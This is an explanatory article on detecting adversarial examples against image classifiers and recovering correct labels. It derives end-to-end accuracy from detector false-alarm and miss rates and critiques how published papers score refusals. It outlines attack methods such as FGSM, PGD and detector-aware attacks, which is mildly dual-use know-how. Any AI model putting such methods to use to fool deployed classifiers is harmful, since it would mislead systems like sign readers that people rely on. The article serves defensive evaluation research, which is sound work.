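# Adversarial example detectors and downstream recovery: how false alarms and missed attacks change end-to-end accuracy

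## How a detector and a recovery step work together

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture a label such as "stop sign", and the alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. In some defences, a detector flags inputs that look suspicious, and a recovery step then tries to get the correct answer for them instead of discarding them. Both steps make mistakes, and the detector's mistakes send some unaltered inputs to the recovery step and let some adversarial ones skip it.

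Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021) give a typical case in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*. Their classifier recognises a photograph of a stop sign with 99.85% confidence. After an attacker adds a perturbation, a pattern of small changes to the pixels, the classifier labels the picture a 120 km/h speed limit with 99.91% confidence. Distrusting low-confidence answers would not have helped here, because the wrong answer had slightly higher confidence than the right one.

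### What an attacker can do

Call the clean image x and the perturbation δ. The attacked image is x′ = x + δ, and the attack works if the classifier's label for x′ differs from its label for x. Researchers limit the size of δ because an attacker with no limit could replace the picture with a different one. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) lists the three usual ways to measure that size: L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. Colour values in a digital image normally run from 0 to 255, so the L∞ limit of 3/255 in *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) lets the attacker change every colour value in the picture by up to three steps.

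An attacker with access to the model's internals finds δ by computing a gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the classifier's error. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ Loss(x, y))

Here y is the true label and ε is the size limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test attack, takes many smaller steps and stays within the limit after each one. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an attack with full knowledge of the system as white-box, one with little or no knowledge as black-box, and anything in between as grey-box. A black-box attacker can query the system and observe its outputs, or build a substitute model, attack that, and hope the same attack works on the real system.

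Researchers use the terms white-box, grey-box and black-box differently once a defence is in place. For an attacker who knows the classifier completely but ignores the defence, Wan and Yang use white-box, Kherchouche and colleagues use grey-box, and Meng and Chen use black-box. Because the labels vary, anyone judging a published result has to check what the attacker knew about the detector and the recovery step. An attack built with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack.

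An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label. Untargeted attacks succeed more easily and need smaller changes. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) point out in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* that less plausible target labels require larger perturbations and make it harder to recover what the picture was before the attack.

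### The detector and its two errors

A detector usually computes a score and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to flag an input. *TTP* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) protects CLIP, an OpenAI model that labels a picture by matching it against short text descriptions. Its detector puts a plain border around the image and runs both versions through CLIP's image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers. The two lists are nearly the same for a clean image but differ a good deal for an attacked one, so the detector flags the input if their similarity is 0.8 or lower. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) filters out fine detail instead of adding a border, and flags any input with a similarity below 0.85.

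Any such detector can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate, f, is the share of clean inputs that it flags (false alarms), and the miss rate, m, is the share of adversarial examples that it lets through. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. The ROC curve plots the share of attacks caught (1 − m) against f for every possible threshold, so choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve. Some designers deliberately choose a point with many false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a first stage with a loose threshold, so that it misses few attacks, and a second stage that filters out the false alarms.

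But changing the threshold can't help when a clean image scores as more suspicious than an attack, because any threshold that catches the attack also flags the clean image. Wan and Yang designed VoteAlign to address this problem by requiring a second test to agree before the detector raises an alarm. They compared it with other scores on CLIP, setting every threshold by the same rule to keep f at or below 0.1%. The table shows the results for two attacks.

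| Detection score | False alarms per 100,000 clean images | PGD attacks caught | APGD-DLR attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoteAlign | 27 | 99.97% | 99.48% |
| Border score from TTP | 89 | 95.56% | 59.08% |
| Fine-detail score from Nie and colleagues | 99 | 76.55% | 18.55% |

APGD-DLR is a PGD variant that optimizes a different objective. Against it, the border score misses two attacks in five instead of about one in 23, with the same threshold and the same clean images. A miss rate therefore depends on both the detector and the attack, and is incomplete if a paper reports only one of them. All of these attacks targeted only the classifier and did not try to evade the detector, so even VoteAlign's figures come from a fairly easy test.

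### Ways to recover an answer

Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, distinguish a detection analyser, which outputs yes or no, from a recovery analyser, which outputs the prediction closest to the one before the attack. If the classifier had already misclassified the clean image, perfect recovery in this sense restores the original mistake.

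Several kinds of recovery method purify the input, meaning they clean it before the classifier labels it. Denoising filters out the perturbation as unwanted noise. Kherchouche and colleagues use a standard image filter and have a neural network choose its strength for each image. Diffusion purification adds enough random noise to drown out the perturbation, then removes both with an image generator that has learned to turn noise into images. Inpainting cuts out a suspicious patch and fills the hole based on the surroundings. It suits attacks that can change one small region by any amount, for instance with a printed sticker.

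Rectification tries to recover the correct label. Morimoto and colleagues do this by attacking the adversarial image a second time. An attack that makes the smallest change needed to fool the classifier leaves the image just across the boundary between two labels, so a small push away from the wrong label often restores the right one. Voting runs the classifier on many altered copies of the input, made for example by cropping or recolouring it, and combines the answers. The perturbation is fitted to one exact arrangement of pixels, so it tends to be less effective on the copies.

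### Why rejection is not always enough

Discarding flagged inputs is simpler than recovering them, and for many tasks it is fine. An online service, for example, can refuse a request it suspects is an attack. But a self-driving car needs to know what a flagged sign was. Morimoto and colleagues argue that a car that discards an attacked stop sign will not stop where it should. If the car instead brakes at every flagged sign, it will halt in moving traffic when the attacked sign was a speed limit. In *DDAD*, Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for recovering data that is hard to replace, such as medical images of rare diseases.

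The stop sign example illustrates the problem well but probably overstates the danger to cars now on the road. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that earlier work had mostly tested academic models. They found that attacks on commercial systems succeeded less often overall than expected. One likely reason is that these systems commonly keep detected signs in memory, so an attack that succeeds only briefly may not change what the car does.

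### Four ways to connect the parts

A designer can reject flagged inputs, recover only flagged inputs, recover every input, or, as MagNet does, discard inputs that look far from normal and clean up the rest. The table shows what happens to the stop sign under each arrangement, both clean and attacked, depending on whether the detector flags it.

| Arrangement | Clean, not flagged | Clean, flagged | Attacked, flagged | Attacked, not flagged |
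|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject flagged inputs | "Stop" | No answer | No answer | "120 km/h" |
| Recover flagged inputs only | "Stop" | Treated; "stop" unless the treatment spoils it | Treated; "stop" if recovery works | "120 km/h" |
| Recover every input (no detector) | Treated; "stop" unless the treatment spoils it | Same | Treated; "stop" if recovery works | Same |
| MagNet | Treated; "stop" unless the treatment spoils it | No answer | No answer | Treated; "stop" if recovery works |

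End-to-end accuracy, the share of all inputs that the whole system gets right, is a weighted average over these routes.

The second row is a gated pipeline, the form that most of the recent systems described above take. A false alarm does less harm here than under rejection, because the clean image may still be classified correctly. A missed attack does just as much harm, because the attacked image goes straight to the classifier it was built to fool. In Li and colleagues' tests, undefended CLIP classified an average of 0.0% of attacked images correctly. TTC, an older gated defence, reached 6.8% on attacked images, compared with 39.7% for their own TTP. They attribute TTC's low accuracy mainly to its detector, which let attacked images through as clean.

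Recovering every input removes the detector and its errors, but it also applies the treatment to every clean image. This can lower clean accuracy, depending on the treatment. In the same tests, across eight datasets, undefended CLIP labelled 57.4% of clean images correctly. Averaging its answers over altered copies of every input cut this to 50.1%, while TTP, which uses a detector, kept 57.1%. R-TPT, which has no detector and adjusts CLIP's text prompts for each input, kept 57.3% on clean images and scored 35.3% on attacked ones. MTA, which combines altered copies more selectively, raised clean accuracy to 58.3%. A detector is therefore most useful when treating every input would lower clean accuracy a lot.

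A gate also saves time. Nie and colleagues measured about 4 milliseconds for a clean image and 26 for an attacked one in their gated pipeline, compared with 176 for either in R-TPT. Where nearly all images are clean, that difference might be enough to choose the gated pipeline before considering accuracy.

### MagNet's design

MagNet sends the unflagged inputs to recovery, the reverse of a gated pipeline. Meng and Chen assume that natural images of a given kind occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel combinations, and that adversarial examples lie off it. They named the method after a magnet, which pulls in nearby iron particles but cannot move distant ones. The detector rejects inputs far from the surface, and the recovery step pulls closer ones back toward it.

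Both parts use autoencoders, neural networks that compress an image and rebuild it. The designers train these on clean images only, so they rebuild ordinary pictures well and unusual ones badly. An input then passes through the following steps:

1. The first detector measures the reconstruction error, E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖, where ae(x) is the rebuilt image. A large error means that the input lies far from normal data.
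2. On harder images, further detectors compare the classifier's output probabilities for x with those for ae(x). A small perturbation may barely change the reconstruction error and still make these two sets of probabilities disagree.
3. If any detector's score passes its threshold, the system rejects the input.
4. Otherwise an autoencoder, here called the reformer, rebuilds the image, and the classifier labels the rebuilt version.

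The thresholds are set using clean validation images, with a limit on the rate of false alarms. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the limit was 0.1% per detector, and accuracy on clean images fell from 99.4% to 99.1%. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the limits were 0.5% for the reconstruction detector and 1% for the probability detectors, and accuracy fell from 90.6% to 86.8%.

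That second drop is 3.8 points, though Meng and Chen call it small, and both parts of the system seem to contribute. In a separate experiment with slightly different autoencoders and no detectors, rebuilding every image lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 1.9 points. The three detectors may together reject up to 2.5% of clean images. These two losses add up to roughly 3.8 points.

In return, the reformer can still correct an attack that the detectors miss, which would not happen in a gated pipeline. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the detectors caught attacks with large perturbations and the reformer repaired those with small ones. Accuracy dipped for perturbations in between, where neither worked best. These results assume an attacker who does not know the defence, and *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reported breaking it within months.

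Meng and Chen count MagNet's decision on an adversarial example as correct if the system either labels the image properly or rejects it. This is why MagNet can score 99.9% on CIFAR-10 images attacked with the fast gradient sign method but only 86.8% on clean ones. The higher score does not mean that it recognises attacked images better than clean ones. This way of counting is reasonable for a system that is allowed to refuse, but the car at the junction still fails to obey a stop sign when it rejects the image.

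## Calculating end-to-end accuracy from the detector's errors

The end-to-end accuracy of a gated pipeline, E, is the average of the accuracies on its four paths, weighted by the share of inputs that take each path. These shares depend on the attack share q (the proportion of inputs that are adversarial) and the detector's false positive rate f and miss rate m.

| Path | Share of all inputs | Accuracy on this path |
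|---|---|---|
| Clean, passed on | (1 − q)(1 − f) | a |
| Clean, sent to recovery (false alarm) | (1 − q)f | b |
| Attacked, sent to recovery | q(1 − m) | r |
| Attacked, passed on (missed attack) | qm | u |

Adding the four products gives:

E = (1 − q)[(1 − f)a + fb] + q[(1 − m)r + mu]

The first square bracket is the system's accuracy on clean inputs, and the second is its accuracy on attacked inputs. If a paper reports both, readers can calculate end-to-end accuracy for their own value of q, which they cannot do from a single combined score.

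With a perfect detector, f and m are both zero and E becomes (1 − q)a + qr. Subtracting the real system's E from this leaves the accuracy that the detector's errors cost:

Loss = (1 − q)f(a − b) + qm(r − u)

So a false alarm lowers accuracy only to the extent that recovery does worse than the plain classifier on clean images. If the two do equally well, then a = b and false alarms add time without reducing accuracy. With MTA, which scored slightly higher on clean images than undefended CLIP, false alarms might even raise accuracy. The loss from a missed attack is the accuracy that recovery would have restored. If recovery is useless, missed attacks therefore look harmless to anyone who judges the detector by this loss, because the system would have got those images wrong anyway.

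### An invented example

Suppose that 1% of inputs are attacks, and that the detector flags 5% of clean inputs and misses 10% of attacks. The classifier gets 95% of clean inputs right, but only 85% if they go through recovery first. Recovery gets 80% of attacked inputs right, and the classifier alone gets 5%. In symbols, q = 0.01, f = 0.05, m = 0.10, a = 0.95, b = 0.85, r = 0.80 and u = 0.05. This is what happens to a million inputs:

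| Path | Inputs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, passed on | 940,500 | 893,475 |
| Clean, sent to recovery | 49,500 | 42,075 |
| Attacked, sent to recovery | 9,000 | 7,200 |
| Attacked, passed on | 1,000 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 942,800 |

The gated pipeline's accuracy is therefore 94.28%, compared with 94.10% for the classifier with no defence and 84.95% when every input is recovered. A perfect detector would raise the pipeline's accuracy to 94.85%.

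The gate adds only 1,800 correct answers per million inputs here. It corrects the answers for 6,750 attacked inputs that the classifier would have got wrong, but it also introduces errors on 4,950 clean ones. Although the detector catches nine attacks in ten, false alarms outnumber caught attacks by more than five to one because there are so many more clean inputs.

False alarms also account for 4,950 of the 5,700 answers lost relative to a perfect detector, and missed attacks account for the other 750. Halving the false positive rate would recover 2,475 answers, over three times as many as catching every attack. Missed attacks may still matter more than these counts suggest, because E counts all wrong answers equally, and a wrong answer that an attacker chose may do a lot more harm than an ordinary mistake. On attacked inputs alone, the pipeline raises accuracy from 5% to 72.5%, a big improvement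 that has little effect on E.

### When the gate is worth having

The same subtraction works for the other two arrangements. A gated pipeline differs from an undefended classifier only on flagged inputs, so it beats having no recovery when the attacks it rescues outnumber the clean inputs it spoils:

q(1 − m)(r − u) > (1 − q)f(a − b)

Compared with recovering everything, the pipeline differs only on the inputs that the detector passes on. It comes out ahead when the clean inputs it spares outnumber the missed attacks that recovery would have saved:

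(1 − q)(1 − f)(a − b) > qm(r − u)

Solving each condition for q gives the range of attack shares in which the gate is the best of the three, assuming that recovery harms clean inputs (a > b) and helps attacked ones (r > u):

f(a − b) / [f(a − b) + (1 − m)(r − u)] < q < (1 − f)(a − b) / [(1 − f)(a − b) + m(r − u)]

In the example, the lower limit is 0.005/0.680, or about 0.7%, and the upper limit is 0.095/0.170, or about 56%. The table shows how the scores change on either side of these limits.

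| Attack share | No recovery | Gated pipeline | Recover everything | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94.91% | 94.48% | 85.00% | 94.99% |
| 1% | 94.10% | 94.28% | 84.95% | 94.85% |
| 10% | 86.00% | 92.30% | 84.50% | 93.50% |
| 50% | 50.00% | 83.50% | 82.50% | 87.50% |
| 80% | 23.00% | 76.90% | 81.00% | 83.00% |

If only one input in a thousand is an attack, this pipeline is less accurate than no defence. The detector and the recovery step are the same in every row, so a test in a paper on half clean and half attacked images can show a gain of more than 33 points for a system that would lose accuracy in ordinary use.

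The lower limit is below the upper one whenever f + m < 1. Any detector that does better than chance meets this condition, since flagging inputs at random at a rate p gives f = p and m = 1 − p, which add up to 1. So even a poor detector that beats chance makes the gate the best choice for some attack share. That share may not be realistic, and a builder often won't know the actual share, q, which an attacker can raise by sending more attacks. It makes sense to calculate the limits first and then check whether the likely range of q falls between them.

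### Measuring each accuracy on the right inputs

The formula for E is exact if a, b, r and u come from the inputs that take each path. It can be badly wrong if the accuracies of the classifier and the recovery step come from the whole test set and f and m come from a detector's paper. This is because a detector flags clean images that are unusual in some way, and these may well be harder than average for the classifier, the recovery step or both.

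Suppose the detector flags 500 out of 10,000 clean images. Over the full set, the classifier is right on 95% and recovery on 85%. Applying those rates to the 500 flagged images gives an estimated loss of 50 correct answers from false alarms. But if the 500 are hard images, the classifier might get only 300 right and recovery 280, a loss of 20. If they instead have fine textures that the detector mistakes for a perturbation and the recovery step smooths away, the classifier might get 450 right but recovery only 250. The loss would then be 200, four times the estimate.

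The attractor defence, for which Zhang and colleagues built the detection and recovery analysers described earlier, looks like a real case of heavy damage. With the false positive rate set to 0.5%, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 90.0% to 89.6% when they switched on both analysers. That is about 40 fewer correct answers on 10,000 test images, of which the detector flagged only about 50. Rounding makes the ratio uncertain, but a−b on those flagged images must be around 0.8. The design of the recovery analyser suggests why. When it takes an image to be an untargeted attack, it picks the class whose hidden watermark signal is weakest, on the theory that the attack pushed that signal down. On a clean image nothing has pushed any signal down, so the weakest one has little to do with the right label.

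Accuracy on attacked inputs can mislead in the same way. MagNet's detectors mostly catch large perturbations, while its recovery step works best on small ones. A gated pipeline built from similar parts would send the recovery step the attacks it handles worst, so a value of r measured on all attacks would be too high.

Comparing arrangements takes even more care than calculating E, because it involves answers that the system never gave. To measure the accuracy lost to false alarms, a tester has to run the flagged clean inputs both through recovery and straight through the classifier. Measuring the accuracy lost to missed attacks requires the same two runs on the missed attacks, and measuring the gain over no recovery requires them on the caught ones. The simplest solution is to run every test input both ways and store the detector's score and both labels. The tester can then count the correct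 answers for any threshold and reweight them for any attack share, without multiplying averages.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, tried to compare published detectors, but most papers gave only separate error rates. He therefore added up the false positive rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate, and subtracted the total from 100%. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, this gave 100 − (20 + 19 + 5) = 56%. Tramèr notes that this estimate is pessimistic, because it counts an image twice if the classifier mislabels it and the detector also flags it. If the three kinds of error overlapped as much as possible, the failures would total 20% and the score would be 80%. The published rates therefore put the score between 56% and 80%, and only results for individual images could narrow that range.

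The calculation also depends on which attacks a paper includes. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a second network to check the classifier's predictions. It tests only successful attacks on images that the classifier originally labels correctly, so every missed attack produces a wrong answer and u is exactly zero. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 5.6%, the detector misses 57% of successful attacks when the attacker also targets the detector. At least 96.4% of attempts succeeded, so counting every attempt would probably change little.

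In other cases, the choice makes a large difference. Zhang and colleagues tried an attack on MNIST that applies one fixed perturbation to every image. Their detector missed a third of the successful attacks, but only 0.3% of attempts succeeded, so about 0.1% of all attempts both fooled the classifier and got past the detector. Either way of counting can work in the formula, as long as q, m, r and u all refer to the same set of attacks. Taking m from successful attacks and q from all attempts gives the wrong answer.

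### What counts as a correct result

We can still calculate end-to-end accuracy for a detector that simply refuses flagged inputs, but we have to decide how to score refusals. This means choosing values for b and r in the formula instead of measuring them.

Researchers widely agree that refusing a clean input is an error, so b = 0. Without this rule, a system could get a perfect score by refusing everything. They disagree more about refused attacks. The usual definition of robust error comes from work on classifiers that always answer, and it counts anything other than the right label as an error, so r = 0. Tramèr, *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) and *GAT* (2019) instead count a refused attack as a success, so r = 1. *GAT* notes that error and accuracy then no longer sum to 100%, because a refused attack is neither a mistake nor a correct label. It therefore reports accuracy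 for clean images and error for attacked ones, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

Tramèr's measure, robust accuracy with detection, also differs from E in that an image counts as a success only if the system labels the clean version correctly and either correctly labels or refuses every altered version within the attacker's limit. Because the same image has to pass both tests, the score doesn't depend on the attack share and can't be higher than the accuracy on clean images. This is much stricter than a weighted average, where a system can make up for failures on attacked images with successes on clean ones. Nobody can check every altered version, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have, and the result is an estimate.

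A system can detect most attacks and still label few of the attacked images correctly. Zhang and colleagues detected 92.9% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 by JSMA, which changes a few pixels drastically. They report an overall attack success rate of 7.1%, which counts every detected attack as stopped. But their recovery step found the right label for only 10.9% of the detected images, so the system correctly labelled about 10% of these attacked images (92.9% × 10.9%). The 7.1% figure is the relevant one for a login system that can turn people away, but a self-driving car that had to read a sign would get it right only about 10% of the time.

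### One system with several scores

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that shows how much the scoring rule and the attack share can matter together. The detector compares two representations of each image. One is the list of numbers that the classifier computes internally. For the other, the detector rounds every pixel value to a neighbouring prime number, a step called prime quantization. A pixel value of 0.38, for instance, is scaled to 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41. A secret bit determines whether the detector rounds down to 0.37 or up to 0.41, so an attacker can't predict the outcome.

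The detector then finds the reference images closest to the input in each representation and measures how differently the two sets of neighbours are arranged. An attack tends to move an image towards the wrong class in the classifier's representation without moving it in the same way among the rounded images. A small standard classifier uses six such measurements to label the input clean or adversarial, and there is no recovery step.

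Kaul and colleagues tested 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images for each of eight attacks. They define end-to-end accuracy as the share of these 2,000 images that are either attacked and detected, or clean, passed by the detector and correctly labelled by the classifier. This corresponds to b = 0, r = 1, u = 0 and q = 0.5 in the formula. Accuracy ranged from 93.9% to 94.8% across the eight attacks.

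This score can be broken down using their other figures. Against PGD, end-to-end accuracy was 94.4% and the detector caught 97.07% of attacks. Since the score is the average of the clean and attacked halves, the system must have handled about 91.7% of the clean images correctly. The detector was right on 97.57% of all images, so by the same arithmetic it passed about 98.1% of the clean ones. That makes f about 1.9%, and the classifier's accuracy on the clean images it received about 93.5%. These numbers are approximate because they come from averages over several runs.

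The table uses them to score the same detector by different rules. The calculation assumes that missed attacks always get a wrong label and that flagged clean images are no harder to classify than unflagged ones. The last row adds the invented recovery step from above, with r = 0.80 and b = 0.85.

| Scoring rule | Half the inputs attacked | 1% attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an attack is correct (as published) | 94.4% | 91.8% |
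| Any refusal is an error | 45.9% | 90.8% |
| No defence, every attack succeeds | 46.8% | 92.6% |
| Flagged inputs go to recovery and need the right label | 85.5% | 93.2% |

When half the inputs are attacked, the same system scores 94% under one scoring rule and 46% under the other. The lower score is slightly worse than having no defence. Under that rule, this will be true of any detector that only refuses inputs, because a refusal can lose a correct answer but never gain one.

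At 1% attacks, the detector scores below the undefended classifier, even under the generous rule that credits it for refusing attacks. It gains just under a point from those refusals but loses about 1.8 points by refusing clean images that the classifier would mostly have labelled correctly. On these figures, it needs an attack share of about 1.8% to break even. Although the detector is correct on about 97.6% of the images, it falls behind entirely because of a false positive rate that would be considered low in most papers. A recovery step helps at this attack share mainly by labelling most of the falsely flagged images.

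The detector may still be good, and the published rule is fair for a service that can safely refuse requests and has many attackers. But the 94% score comes from a test in which half the images are attacks, and a builder can't use it on its own to predict accuracy for other mixes.

The score also depends on the attack. In a broader test with 13 attacks, end-to-end accuracy was between 93.1% and 94.9% for 12 of them, but 73.2% for Gaussian blur. The blur figure is hard to reconcile with the others. The detector caught 73.0% of the blurred images, so if it handled about 92% of the clean images correctly, as it did for the other attacks, the average should be closer to 83%. The detection rate for blur varied by about ten percentage points between runs, so the accuracy and detection figures may come from different runs.

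None of these attacks took the detector into account. In a separate CIFAR-10 test where the attacker knew the design, detection depended on keeping the bits secret. The detection rate fell steadily from 86.7% when the attacker knew none of the bits to 76.2% with half of them and 55.2% with all of them, which Kaul and colleagues describe as near chance.

### Accuracy for systems that may refuse to answer

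Researchers had measures for classifiers that can abstain long before they applied those measures to adversarial examples. In selective classification, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) sets out the main measures. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Generalized risk is the share of all inputs, including refused ones, that the system answers wrongly.

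If the invented pipeline refused flagged inputs instead of recovering them, it would answer 941,500 of the million inputs, a coverage of 94.15%. It would get 47,975 of those wrong, which is a selective risk of 5.1% and a generalized risk of 4.8%. A paper could truthfully report 94.9% accuracy on answered inputs, higher than the undefended classifier's 94.1%, but the share of all inputs answered correctly would fall from 94.1% to 89.4%. Accuracy on answered inputs therefore means little without the coverage, and both figures depend on the attack share, as E does.

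Researchers compare systems over all thresholds instead of one by plotting selective risk against coverage and calculating the area under the curve (AURC), where lower is better. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific reasoning with an option to abstain, reports AURC and the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. Traub and colleagues argue that AURC gives far too much weight to errors made with high confidence.

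Suppose, for example, that a system ranks ten predictions by confidence and one of them is wrong. If the wrong one ranks first, the selective risk is 1 when the system answers one input, 1/2 when it answers two, and so on down to 1/10, for an average of 0.29. Moving the error from first place to second lowers the average by 0.10, but moving it from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.01. With generalized risk, each one-place move down lowers the average by the same 0.01. Traub and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the generalized risk curve (AUGRC), which is the average risk that a wrong answer goes undetected. When they compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, switching to AUGRC substantially changed the methods' rankings on five.

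Neither area is much use for a finished pipeline, because the pipeline runs at one threshold and each area is an average that includes many thresholds nobody would choose. A builder needs to know how bad a refusal is compared with a wrong answer. *ATRO* (2020) sets fixed penalties of 1 for a wrong answer, c for a refusal and 0 for a correct answer. If c is zero, the system can refuse everything without penalty. If there are only two possible labels and c is at least 1/2, refusing is never better than guessing, because a random guess is wrong only half the time.

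The same penalty for a refusal can help decide whether to refuse flagged inputs or recover them. In the invented example, the detector flags 58,500 inputs, and recovery gets 49,275 of them right, or 84.2%. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, recovering a flagged input has an average penalty of 0.158, so refusing is better only if its penalty is lower than that. A wrong answer would have to be more than six times as bad as a refusal. This might be true of a system that approves payments, where a person can look at the refused ones later, but probably not of one that reads road signs in traffic.

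A fixed penalty for refusal ignores the size of the perturbation, though, and *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows why that can be a problem. The paper examines CCAT, a training method that makes a classifier less confident on attacked images so that it can refuse them. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a perturbation limit of 0.4, CCAT scored 75.50% when refusing an attack counted as a success. It refused only 1.82% of clean images. Yet for 99.30% of the test images, some perturbation of 0.02 or less, about five brightness steps out of 255, made it refuse. A good classifier should have no trouble with changes that small. An attacker who just wants to stop the system from working could therefore make it refuse nearly every image, and the usual score would count those refusals as successes.

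Chen and colleagues make the penalty for a refusal depend on the size of the perturbation. Refusing a clean image is penalized as much as a wrong answer, and the penalty falls or stays the same as the perturbation grows. Since different applications need different penalties, they recommend reporting a curve. Each point gives the accuracy when a refusal counts as an error only if the perturbation is at most a fraction, α, of the attacker's limit. At α = 0, refusing the attacker's images carries no penalty, as in Tramèr's measure, and at α = 1 every refusal is an error. If the penalty falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, the average height of the curve is exactly 1 minus the expected loss.

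A pipeline that recovers flagged inputs and always answers has no refusals to count, so its curve is flat. A builder can plot it alongside the curve for a system that refuses. The curves cross at the perturbation size beyond which refusals must not count as errors if refusing is to be the better choice.

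## Judging results that assume a perfect detector

End-to-end accuracy depends on the detector's two error rates, f and m, and the accuracy on each of the four paths. Of these six numbers, many papers on recovery report only r, the accuracy of recovery on attacked images. They justify this by assuming a perfect detector, in which case b and u no longer matter and a is the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

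### Recovery tested on attacked images only

Kao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rectifying adversarial inputs using XAI techniques*, openly assume a detector that "accurately classifies inputs into adversarial and benign samples", and they build only the recovery step. Explainable AI (XAI) methods identify which parts of an input led a model to its answer. Many of them produce a saliency map, which scores each pixel by how much it supports a given label. In an attacked image, the attack probably works through the pixels that most strongly support the wrong label, so weakening them may restore the right one.

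The more successful of their two methods adapts iGOS, an existing technique for making saliency maps. It works as follows:

1. The system takes the classifier's current label for the flagged image and assumes that it is wrong.
2. It makes a blurred copy of the image.
3. It looks for a mask, M, that gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. A low number means that swapping the pixel for its blurred version does a lot to lower the classifier's confidence in the current label. The search uses gradients averaged over a series of intermediate images.
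4. It stops when the confidence has dropped far enough, because too many rounds would destroy features of the original picture.
5. It mixes the attacked image Iₐ with the blurred image I_g, pixel by pixel: Iₐ × M + I_g × (1 − M). If a pixel has the value 200 in the attacked image and 160 in the blurred one, and its mask value is 0.25, the result is 50 + 120 = 170.
6. The classifier labels the mixed image.

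The original iGOS also penalizes masks that are uneven or that blur too much of the image. Kao and colleagues dropped both penalties to pick out individual pixels instead of smooth regions. Their second variant also compresses the image as a JPEG, which removes some of the fine noise.

The table shows how often each variant found the right label for attacked CIFAR-10 images. It also includes an autoencoder, the best of the four simpler methods tested, for comparison. BIM is PGD without the random starting point, and C&W searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

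| Attack | iGOS | iGOS with JPEG | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L2 | 47.0% | 42.2% | 29.3% |
| FGSM, L∞ | 58.1% | 51.2% | 45.5% |
| BIM, L2 | 61.6% | 57.6% | 44.6% |
| BIM, L∞ | 71.2% | 72.9% | 61.7% |
| PGD, L2 | 69.5% | 66.1% | 58.2% |
| PGD, L∞ | 77.8% | 77.8% | 62.4% |
| C&W, L2 | 87.2% | 93.6% | 73.1% |

Recovery ranges from 47% to 94% when the better variant is used for each attack. But a builder has to choose a variant before knowing the attack, and neither variant is best against all of them. The samples also seem small, since the saliency-based scores for C&W all match whole numbers out of 47 (93.6% is 44/47 and 87.2% is 41/47). If the test did use 47 images, the true rate behind the 94% could be between about 83% and 98%.

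None of these figures involve clean images. Kao and colleagues did test their treatment on some clean images and plotted the results for four. They concluded that blurring the important pixels does less damage than deleting them, but did not pursue this further, calling it "out of our research scope" because they assume strong detectors. The plots are also for their other method, which uses a different saliency technique and did worse, so the plots give no value of b for iGOS.

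That value could be low because the method undermines whatever label the classifier currently gives. For a clean image, that label is usually right, so the method blurs the pixels that identify the object, such as a stop sign.

### A test set with the failures removed

The choice of test images can also introduce the assumption of a perfect detector. In *Where Classification Fails, Interpretation Rises*, Nguyen, Georgiev and colleagues (2017) built a detector from two classifiers. The first labels the image. A separate network then produces an attention mask, a map of the pixels that matter most, by covering parts of the image with noise and measuring how much the first classifier's error rises. The second classifier predicts the label from the shape of this mask alone. If the two labels differ, the detector flags the image.

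The detector relies on an attack changing the label without changing the mask much. This mostly held on CIFAR-10, where between 86% and 99.7% of attacked images kept their mask's label, depending on the attack. The detector caught 86% to 96% of successful attacks, but it passed only 61.4% of clean images, so the false-alarm rate f was 38.6%. Nguyen and colleagues traced the false alarms to the second classifier, which was right on only 60% of the masks, compared with 82% for the first classifier on the images.

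They then removed every image with a wrongly classified mask, which left 60% of the test set, and reran the experiment. For all three attacks, the detector now caught every adversarial image, passed every clean image and recovered every original label.

The perfect score on clean images follows from the filter. When the mask's label and the first classifier's label are both correct, they agree, so the detector can't raise a false alarm. The other two scores do give some information, because they show that none of the attacks on these images changed the mask's label. Nguyen and colleagues describe the filter plainly and present the result as a hint of what a better mask generator could achieve. But nobody can apply this filter in practice, because it requires knowing the right label for every input.

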